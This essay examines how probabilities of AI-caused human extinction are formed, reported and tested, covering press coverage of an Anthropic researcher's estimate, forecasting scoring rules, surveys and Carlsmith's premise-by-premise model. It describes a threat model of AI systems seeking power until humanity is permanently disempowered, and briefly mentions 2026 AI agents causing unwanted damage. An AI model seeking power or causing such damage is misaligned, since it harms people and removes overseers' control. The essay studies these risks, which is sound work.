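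Tom's Hardware joked in the subheading of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* that the figure was slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The joke puts a guess about AI on the same scale as a forecast based on a long record. A bookmaker can base the Jets' odds on the team's results and thousands of other football games, and everyone finds out within months whether the team made the playoffs.

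*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) is the most garbled version. The headline attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon, combines it with Coxon's deadline and omits "more than". Chen's list below the headline correctly attributes the number to Hubinger and gives the right period.

Some reports made the researchers' wording more definite, as well as their numbers. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence, and The Next Web reported that the company was not on a path to finding one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted a supporting statement from Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline treats this as agreement about extinction, but permanent loss of control need not kill everyone.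 Christiano wrote that if it happened, "most people could die."

The posts also reached politicians quickly. Sky News reported that on 9 September Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. He addressed it to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the heads of the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Jones may have had good reasons for wanting a treaty, but nobody could have examined the basis of the 10% in the day since Hubinger posted it.

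### Gut feelings and aircraft

Some journalists warned readers about this kind of number. Scribner wrote for Axios that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds" of AI killing off humanity. But his article includes a chart in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% by 2030, and reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99%. Taken literally, Yampolskiy's figure means he can distinguish a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping doom from a one-in-1,000 chance. Readers could easily remember these figures better than the warning.

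Hinton was more open about where the figures come from. He told CNN that "anybody" who estimates such probabilities, which must include himself, is "just giving you their gut feeling." A gut feeling can contain real knowledge, and in decades of work on neural networks Hinton may have noticed things he can't easily put into words. But a listener can't separate that knowledge from his temperament. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, also calls any such estimate a wild guess, but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Nobody can settle their disagreement by examining how each man reached his view.

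The head of safety in Axios' Boeing comparison is talking about the next generation of aircraft, which the company doesn't yet know how to make safe. Hubinger's posts also expressed worry about a future product and an unsolved problem. But a head of aircraft safety could base a number on test results, component failure rates and a long record of accidents, while Hubinger has no record of extinctions to draw on.

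Yet if the head of safety admitted that her 10% was only a gut feeling, most passengers would still refuse to board the new aircraft. They would be relying on her position and her knowledge of the design problem, and an estimate of 5% would deter them as much as one of 20%. The comparison therefore supports taking Hubinger's warning seriously, but it doesn't support his particular number.

### Shendruk's charge

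Shendruk, who uses charts to explain the news in her newsletter Not-Ship, argued on 16 September that the 10% only sounds scientific, because nobody has measured or calculated anything. She calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". A rain forecast rests on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than 100 years of aviation data. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no comparable record. She adds that an agreed method wouldn't help, because there would be nothing to put into the equations. Here she relies on Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that people who forecast extinction have no special knowledge or models.

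Shendruk then points to how widely the estimates vary. She lists Altman at above zero, Amodei at 10% to 25%, Musk at 10% to 30%, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at above 95%. She also charts a 2022 forecasting tournament with answers ranging from 0% to about 75%, and argues that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

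She mainly argues that when a well-known expert states a p(doom), the number rests on the expert's reputation, not on data. "We're being asked to trust the source, not the method," she writes. She also argues that talk of extinction benefits people in the industry and distracts from harms that AI is already causing. As evidence of those harms, she cites a database of more than 1,600 reported incidents, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a scam that used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

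Shendruk is right about what Hubinger published, since his posts contain no data or calculation behind the 10%. The coverage also supports her point about reputation. The BBC and Sky both introduced him as a "top safety researcher", CBS as a "top Anthropic researcher", and Ramkumar as one of the company's top scientists. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly argues that stating a probability implies expertise, and that journalists and other non-technical people take "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title as an expert estimate. The eleven reports only partly support this. Most journalists presented the number as one man's belief, and The Next Web explicitly said that it wasn't a measurement, but they did present his job as the reason to care about it.

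Reputation is sometimes a reasonable substitute for data. A surgeon who says from memory that an operation kills one patient in ten is worth listening to, because she has seen the outcomes of many such operations. Hubinger has never seen the outcome of developing superintelligence. He does know from his job whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he probably knows a good deal about how fast AI is speeding up research. His position is therefore a strong reason to believe the statement about the missing plan, but a very weak one to believe the 10% figure. Shendruk's criticism is fair when applied to the figure, but it doesn't undermine the statement about the plan.

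Her argument from disagreement is also partly sound. Altman, Hendrycks and Yudkowsky are all prominent in the field, so readers can't use prominence to decide which of them to believe. But part of the spread in the estimates comes from how she compiled her list. She defines doom as extinction, although journalists have attached Amodei's range to several outcomes, and "above zero" is hardly an estimate.

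She overstates her case in two places. She claims that expert guesses are no better than a layperson's, citing a survey of thousands of AI researchers that concedes such experts are not accurate forecasters. But an inaccurate expert may still do better than a layperson, and that statement doesn't compare the two. She also claims that a method would improve nothing, but Hubinger could have broken his figure into steps, as Bengio did with his, starting with the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade. Some of the evidence for that step, such as how much research AI systems already do, can be measured. The complaint about distraction is separate, because a well-founded number could also distract people from present harms.

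### Ten years or four

Shendruk also misreported the estimate. She correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" in her opening paragraph, but a few lines later she describes the same estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The date probably comes from Coxon, who had written "by the end of the decade". Hubinger had called Coxon correct, which makes the two deadlines easy to confuse, but he gave his number only for the longer one.

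A 10% risk of extinction by 2030 implies a much higher yearly risk than 10% over a decade. If the yearly risk, r, is constant, humanity's chance of surviving ten years is (1 − r)<sup>10</sup>. For a 10% risk over the decade, this must equal 0.9, so r is about 1%. September 2026 to the end of 2030 is only about 4.3 years, so the same 10% requires a yearly risk of about 2.4%, more than twice as much. If "by 2030" means before the year begins, it requires about 3.1%.

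A yearly risk of 2.4% would add up to about 22% over ten years. Hubinger's wording implies 1% a year, which gives only about a 4.4% chance of extinction by the end of 2030. All of these figures are minimums, since he said "more than". Shendruk was arguing that the number is meaningless, so she had little reason to be careful with it. But a reader who took it from her newsletter would come away with a much more alarming forecast than Hubinger gave.

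The simplifying assumption of a constant yearly risk doesn't fit Hubinger's own view. He thinks present models pose little danger and fears the superintelligence that may follow, so his yearly risk should start near zero and rise later. He doesn't say in his posts when he expects superintelligence. If he expects it in the 2030s, almost none of his 10% falls before 2031, and the 2030 version is even less accurate. If he expects it within two years, most of the 10% could fall before 2031, and Shendruk's date would be nearly right by accident.

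## Can a number for an unprecedented event be justified?

Shendruk's claim that there would be nothing to put into the equations comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, makes a narrower argument than her summary suggests. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't object to forecasting an AI catastrophe as an academic exercise or to guide a private company. They object when governments rely on such forecasts, because people must obey the resulting laws whether or not they believe the forecast. A government that wants to restrict the open release of AI models, for example, owes an explanation to everyone who benefits from those models, and it can't give one if the forecaster behind the policy can't explain the number.

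### Three ways to convince a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Counting past cases becomes less reliable as the cases become less alike. It works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car accidents. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that one could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. People have compared human extinction through AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these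 is evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it, the two questions where most of the uncertainty lies.

A theory can justify a probability without past cases if it describes the situation completely. In one story, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-in-three chance of catching a suspect. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. The asteroid estimate also depends on theory, which works because an impact is purely physical. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some forecasters have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even if it were right, it would help predict only when such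 AI will arrive.

The remaining basis for such a number is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people can't always explain their intuitions, but argue that an intuition is only as good as the past cases or theory behind it. They looked at the reasons participants gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament and found ordinary speculation about what a superintelligent system might do, with hardly any quantitative models. Better models wouldn't remove the guesswork, because a forecaster would still have to estimate the chance that the model is wrong, and the model can't provide that estimate.

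### Why the figures might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that these estimates are probably biased upward. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally think it might do terrible harm. Forecasters may also be a skewed group because their community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that worries a great deal about existential risk. People with a high p(doom) may therefore be more likely to take up forecasting.

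Such biases exist in other fields, but forecasters there can check their estimates against outcomes. If most election forecasters overestimated incumbents' chances, the results of a few elections would reveal the bias. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such outcomes to check against, and they may anchor their next guesses on each published average. Their estimates could then converge without becoming more accurate.

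This part of the argument is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point about scoring is weaker. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They infer that an uncertain forecaster will choose a number near the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. She gets the best expected score by saying about 5%, which is much closer to the top in relative terms (half of 10%, but 500 times 0.01%). But 5% is the probability that follows from her beliefs, so it isn't inflated, and it is the right number to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Besides, nobody was going to score Amodei's answers to journalists, so this incentive can't explain his figures.

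The essay mentions in a footnote that there are also reasons estimates could be too low, but it leaves them out. It argues that people who want to restrict others' freedom must prove their case, so only errors that favour them matter. This may be a good rule for legislation, but it doesn't help us work out whether 10% is too high or too low.

### Forecasters F and G

A forecaster with a good record might still deserve trust without explaining their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could earn that trust for very rare events. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is better by construction, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts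 it would take for the two records to show it.

Whether a number for an unprecedented event can be justified depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecaster gets −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, and a perfect score is zero. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains both rules using the football prediction contests his mathematics department in York runs. The department switched from the Brier score to the logarithmic score after 2014, and some players who gambled on probabilities of 0% or 100%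 near the end finished with minus infinity. Under either rule, forecasters who want the best average score should state what they really believe.

To see what G's habit costs, let p be the true probability of an event. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that the average Brier penalty for stating q is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)<sup>2</sup>

Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), because the outcome is partly luck. Stating a probability q instead of the true probability p adds a penalty of (q − p)<sup>2</sup>. G's penalty is therefore (0.01 − p)<sup>2</sup> on events with a true probability below 1% and zero on the rest. Averaged over the range from 0 to 1%, the penalty is 0.01<sup>2</sup>/3. Only one event in a hundred falls in that range, so the average across all of G's forecasts is 0.01<sup>3</sup>/3, or about 0.00000033. Forecasting Research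 Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives the Brier score of superforecasters, people selected for their excellent forecasting records, as 0.086, which is about 260,000 times G's average penalty.

Under the logarithmic score, G's average loss on an event with p below 1% is p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99). Averaging this across all forecasts in the same way gives about 0.01<sup>2</sup>/4, or 0.000025.

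Luck moves the scores far more than this. The variance of a single forecast's score, V, is about 0.039 under the Brier rule and 0.25 under the logarithmic rule. If F and G each answer N questions of their own, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 2V/N. For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the gap in their expected scores must be 1.645 times the standard deviation, which is the square root of that variance. This requires

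N = 1.645<sup>2</sup> × 2V / gap<sup>2</sup>

forecasts from each of them, or about 2 trillion with the Brier score and 2 billion with the logarithmic score.

The essay gives about a trillion for the Brier score and about a hundred million for the logarithmic score. Its footnote uses only orders of magnitude and drops the constants, which hardly matters for the Brier score. For the logarithmic score, the gap is a quarter of 0.01<sup>2</sup>, which multiplies the answer by sixteen, and the other constants raise it a little further. The correct figure is about twenty times the one given, which makes the essay's case look even stronger.

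### The same questions

But the huge numbers come mostly from the assumption that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, they give identical forecasts on 99 questions out of 100, so luck on those questions affects both scores equally and cancels out. The variance of the difference between their scores on each question is then about 0.01<sup>4</sup>/3 with the Brier score and 0.01<sup>2</sup>/4 with the logarithmic score, and the number of questions needed falls to about 81,000 and 108,000 respectively.

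Nearly all of those questions are wasted, because F and G disagree only about events with true probabilities below 1%. A test that used only such events would need about a thousand of them. That estimate is rough because only about five would happen.

| Test | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as the essay estimates | About 1 trillion | About 100 million |
| Different questions, with the constants included | About 2 trillion | About 2 billion |
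| Same questions | About 81,000 | About 108,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | About 800 | About 1,100 |

Forecasters are sometimes compared on different questions. ForecastBench compares AI systems with human forecasters, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the AI systems are scored on entirely different questions from those the superforecasters answered in mid-2024. ForecastBench's organisers adjust for difficulty, but the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. MacKay goes further and says scores from different tournaments cannot be compared fairly. A forecaster who always states the local frequency of rain gets an average Brier penalty of 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, but is no more skilful in the drier town.

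G's overestimation can also be detected without comparing G to F. G assigns exactly 1% to every event in the lowest range, but their average probability is half that. If 1% were right, about 20 out of 2,000 such events would happen, but only about 10 will. A shortfall that large would occur by luck only about once in a hundred tries if 1% were right. This test checks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable", which is wrong in G's case.

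Average scores are a poor way to judge forecasts of extreme events. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a mathematical proof that no proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, can reliably distinguish the true distribution of outcomes from a forecast that is wrong only about extreme events. The paper therefore proposes separate calibration checks for those events.

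Earthquake research shows that forecasts of rare events can be tested. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) describe how researchers divide a region into small cells, use rival models to estimate the chance of an earthquake in each one, and score them all on the same cells. In the days before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, the estimated chance of a strong earthquake nearby was about one in a thousand. At such low probabilities, the choice of scoring rule matters. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 0.3%, but the logarithmic score gives the zero forecast an infinite penalty if an earthquake occurs.

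Testing a forecaster who says 10% would be even easier. If the true probabilities were close to zero, 29 comparable cases in which nothing happened would be enough, because a run like that has less than a 5% chance if 10% is correct. Although so few cases would be needed, Hubinger's figure can't be checked this way, because there are no comparable cases and an extinction would leave no survivors to record it. Redesigning the test can't solve that problem, and the problem is enough to support the essay's conclusion about track records.

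Researchers have tried to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would help with AI, because it depends on effort bringing forecasters closer to the truth. When there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to copy the last published average.

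Even a very good record on ordinary questions can mislead. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the best contestants were almost perfect. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in underlying accuracy, because the best contestants all gave nearly the same answers and a few of the many weaker ones got lucky.

### In defence of numbers for events that happen once

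Some critics of p(doom) go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and say that a probability has no meaning unless the event can repeat. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, answered them in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) with the example of engineers studying whether people can reach Mars by 2050. If they conclude that it is "very unlikely", a space agency will want to know how unlikely, since it might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance. The engineers could invent more phrases for degrees of unlikelihood, but a percentage would be simpler.

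Alexander also offers a practical test of whether such a number means anything. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, might give a 17% chance that a president faces impeachment. Events the team rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used its numbers would earn more than one who used random numbers. Alexander thinks it would be perverse to deny that 17% is the probability just because this vote can happen only once.

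This convincingly answers people who reject all such probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with it. It is a much weaker defense of p(doom). Samotsvety's 17% is valuable because the group has a record of reliable forecasts, checked against outcomes, and no such record is possible for forecasts of extinction. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100 at 20% and asks readers to treat that number exactly like his other probabilities, but his evidence for trusting forecasters comes from questions whose answers later became known.

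Scott Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but argues that nobody is completely ignorant. With no knowledge at all, he says, the right answer would be 50%. But we know that technologies almost never threaten to destroy the world, which lowers the number, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which raises it again. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* responds to each of his five arguments. The 50% is easy to challenge because it depends on how the outcomes are divided. Someone who knows nothing and considers only extinction and survival gets 50% for extinction, but splitting survival into permanent loss of control and everything else changes the answer to 33%. With plenty of evidence the starting probability stops mattering, but evidence here is scarce, so two careful people could start with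 different probabilities and still disagree widely after considering it.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that changes in a forecast are informative even when its level is doubtful. In December 2021, forecasters on her site put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. This rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, newspapers ran articles confidently predicting no invasion, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". The percentages were easier to follow than these statements. But forecasters could watch troops gather at a border and had many earlier invasions for comparison.

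Hickman imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an enormous AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise that first estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These numbers are inconsistent, since a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterward is already one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. She seems not to have noticed, but the slip supports her argument that people should use numbers, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying".

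Numbers don't guarantee that people understand each other, though. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a p(doom) about a thousand times smaller. They suspect that experts express vague fears as percentages, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

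### The *Challenger* engineers

A government can't always wait for a well-founded probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues this using the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned months earlier that the seals could fail. On the freezing night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. Their managers agreed at first, then gave way under pressure from NASA, where one manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

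NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic shuttle failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials to draw on. The shuttle had already flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even with a 1 in 100 risk per flight, there was a 79% chance of that happening. Price concludes that this case differs from AI in degree. Decision-makers often have only rough, disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement, and they are still making a decision if they do nothing.

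The comparison with the Thiokol engineers, like the one with Boeing's head of safety, is a better reason to listen to worried experts than to believe their numbers. The engineers were worried about a part their company had built, a failure they could describe and a temperature they could measure. Price acknowledges that expertise was unusually clear in their case. Later flights also made it possible to check whose risk estimate had been closer. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two crews, or about one loss per 68 missions. Nobody will be able to compare Amodei and his critics using a record like that.

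Price also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Risk analysts express this idea through expected loss, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines as the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then block any project by claiming a sufficiently terrible outcome, however improbable. Price answers that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute whether those probabilities deserve any belief, so Price can't use them to answer the objection.

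The two sides disagree above all about who carries the burden of proof. Price borrows a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas between two institutions that each try to avoid the worse mistake. An emergency room admits many people who aren't having a heart attack so that it doesn't miss someone who is, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it doesn't convict someone innocent. Price treats AI risk like the emergency room and puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it more like the court because they are thinking of laws that would take away people's freedom. Each position makes sense for different measures. A rough warning is enough to justify safety tests that cost little and do no lasting harm, while a ban on developing AI needs a much stronger case.

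Some economists think the exact number matters little. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay large sums to prevent extinction even if its probability were low. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that carries it at all. This makes a precise figure less necessary, but a government still needs some judgement about probability to compare AI with pandemics, nuclear war and other uses of its money.

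### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can at least show the separate judgements behind a number. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He considers the danger that AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and end up permanently in control. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power would allow them to do. He gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

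| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power are much harder to build than ones that would seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
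| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and gives reasons for each step. He puts the fifth premise at only 40%, for example, because $1 trillion of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He doesn't go lower because the situation would already be dire by then, and he thinks it far from certain that the world would get it under control. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, but prefers them to a phrase like "significant risk" because they convey his best guess and make it easier for people to disagree productively.

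Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that multiplying six guesses only produces another guess. Some of what Carlsmith writes supports them. When he put low and high values into the formula, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also writes that most of the people he talks to about these questions are friends and colleagues who were already worried, which is the selection effect Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

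The number of steps can distort the answer too. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for any premise will get 51% with three premises, 26% with six and 11% with ten, whatever the subject. Carlsmith knew this and tried a version with three premises, which also came out at about 5%. That is a weak check because he already knew which answer to expect. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so his method tends to underestimate the total.

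The opposite method starts from the ways humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and co-authors, uses it to produce rough estimates of p(doom). One estimates the chance that each way fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the results. With four ways to survive and an even chance of failure for each, p(doom) would be about 6%. This method errs in the other direction, because leaving out a way to survive makes doom look more likely than it is. Readers who see both lists can look for what is missing from each, which they cannot do with a number that comes with no list.

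### What an explanation adds

A sceptic can say which of Carlsmith's premises is wrong, but a bare 25% comes with no stated premises to dispute. If safe systems are easier to build than he thought, and the third premise deserves 10% rather than 40%, the total falls to 1.3%. He and the sceptic can then argue about a technical question that new experiments could help to answer. Some premises also resemble the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They think people can usefully predict what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, if the milestone is clear, because such predictions come true or fail within a few years.

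If a forecaster explains an estimate, readers can also tell which part of it new evidence affects. The attacks by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 bear mainly on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, since people had put to use agents that then did damage nobody wanted. The damage was tiny compared with $1 trillion, so the attacks are much weaker evidence about the fifth. Readers can't do the same with Hubinger's 10%, because he didn't say which dangers it includes or whether he had already counted those attacks.

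Carlsmith's revision shows how quickly this advantage can disappear. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the six premises. If he had become completely certain of the first two premises and changed nothing else, the product would have been 9.9%. He had said he might add a percentage point or two for other scenarios in which AI seeks power. So either he had become almost certain that people would be able to build such systems and want to, or he had grown more pessimistic about what would happen afterward. Readers can't tell from the note which it was, though the two would call for different responses from a government.

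Showing how an estimate was calculated can reveal that it changed mostly for reasons unrelated to new evidence. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* builds an estimate from eleven claims. Its author had previously used a method that lowered his result by more than a factor of ten, and he later judged that method completely wrong. New evidence raised his estimate modestly, but most of the increase came from replacing the method. If he had published only the new total, readers might have thought that AI had become much more dangerous in a year. Even with the calculation shown, two decimal places are far too precise for a number that can change more than tenfold with the choice of formula.

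Explaining an estimate doesn't make it accurate. Carlsmith's 5% has no better track record than Amodei's 25%, and a long chain of reasoning could make a guess look more scientific than it is. But a legislator who can't tell whether 5% is right can still ask why Carlsmith gave the third premise 40%, what experiment would change that number, and how much the experiment would cost.

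## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

A legislator who can't examine the reasoning behind Amodei's 25% could ask whether other informed people arrive at similar figures, as Nolan did when she set Hubinger's "more than 10%" beside a survey of machine learning researchers. Agreement can be good evidence. If twelve engineers inspect a bridge separately and each puts the chance of a collapse near 10%, the figure deserves more trust than if only one had given it, provided they all mean the same thing by "collapse" and aren't all relying on the same faulty drawing.

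### Experts and superforecasters

The most elaborate attempt to collect such figures is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the written reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor examined. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. Participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and could earn money by persuading others and predicting their answers. People signed up to take part, so there is no response rate.

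Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reports that "extinction" meant AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" meant it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
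| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' 3% is the median of only 29 widely varying answers. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, and the two groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk.

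Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts was about what powerful AI would do rather than when it would arrive. After the tournament, participants gave new estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same technology.

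The organisers have since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of AI models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

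The experts' 3% estimate for extinction isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' mistake also matters less given their answers about AGI. Even if they had been certain in 2022 that AGI was coming by 2070, they would have put extinction at about 1%, still far below 10%.

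Experts and superforecasters both scored much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is evidence against Shendruk's claim that expert guesses are no better than a layperson's, but it covers only short-term questions, and individual forecasters still failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

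### How much depends on the wording

The survey that Shendruk cited is much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted it for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, they wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. Some respondents, chosen at random, answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

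| Stated cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than the general outcome, yet its median was twice as high. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year deadline hardly changed the answers, so either respondents expected nearly all of the danger within a century or they paid little attention to the date.

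Wording had even larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also describe a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to a reader of its announcement, thought experts would be less affected because most had already formed a view, but the tournament didn't test this.

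Grace and colleagues say such effects suggest that even the average answer may be unreliable. They warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, but still consider them among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

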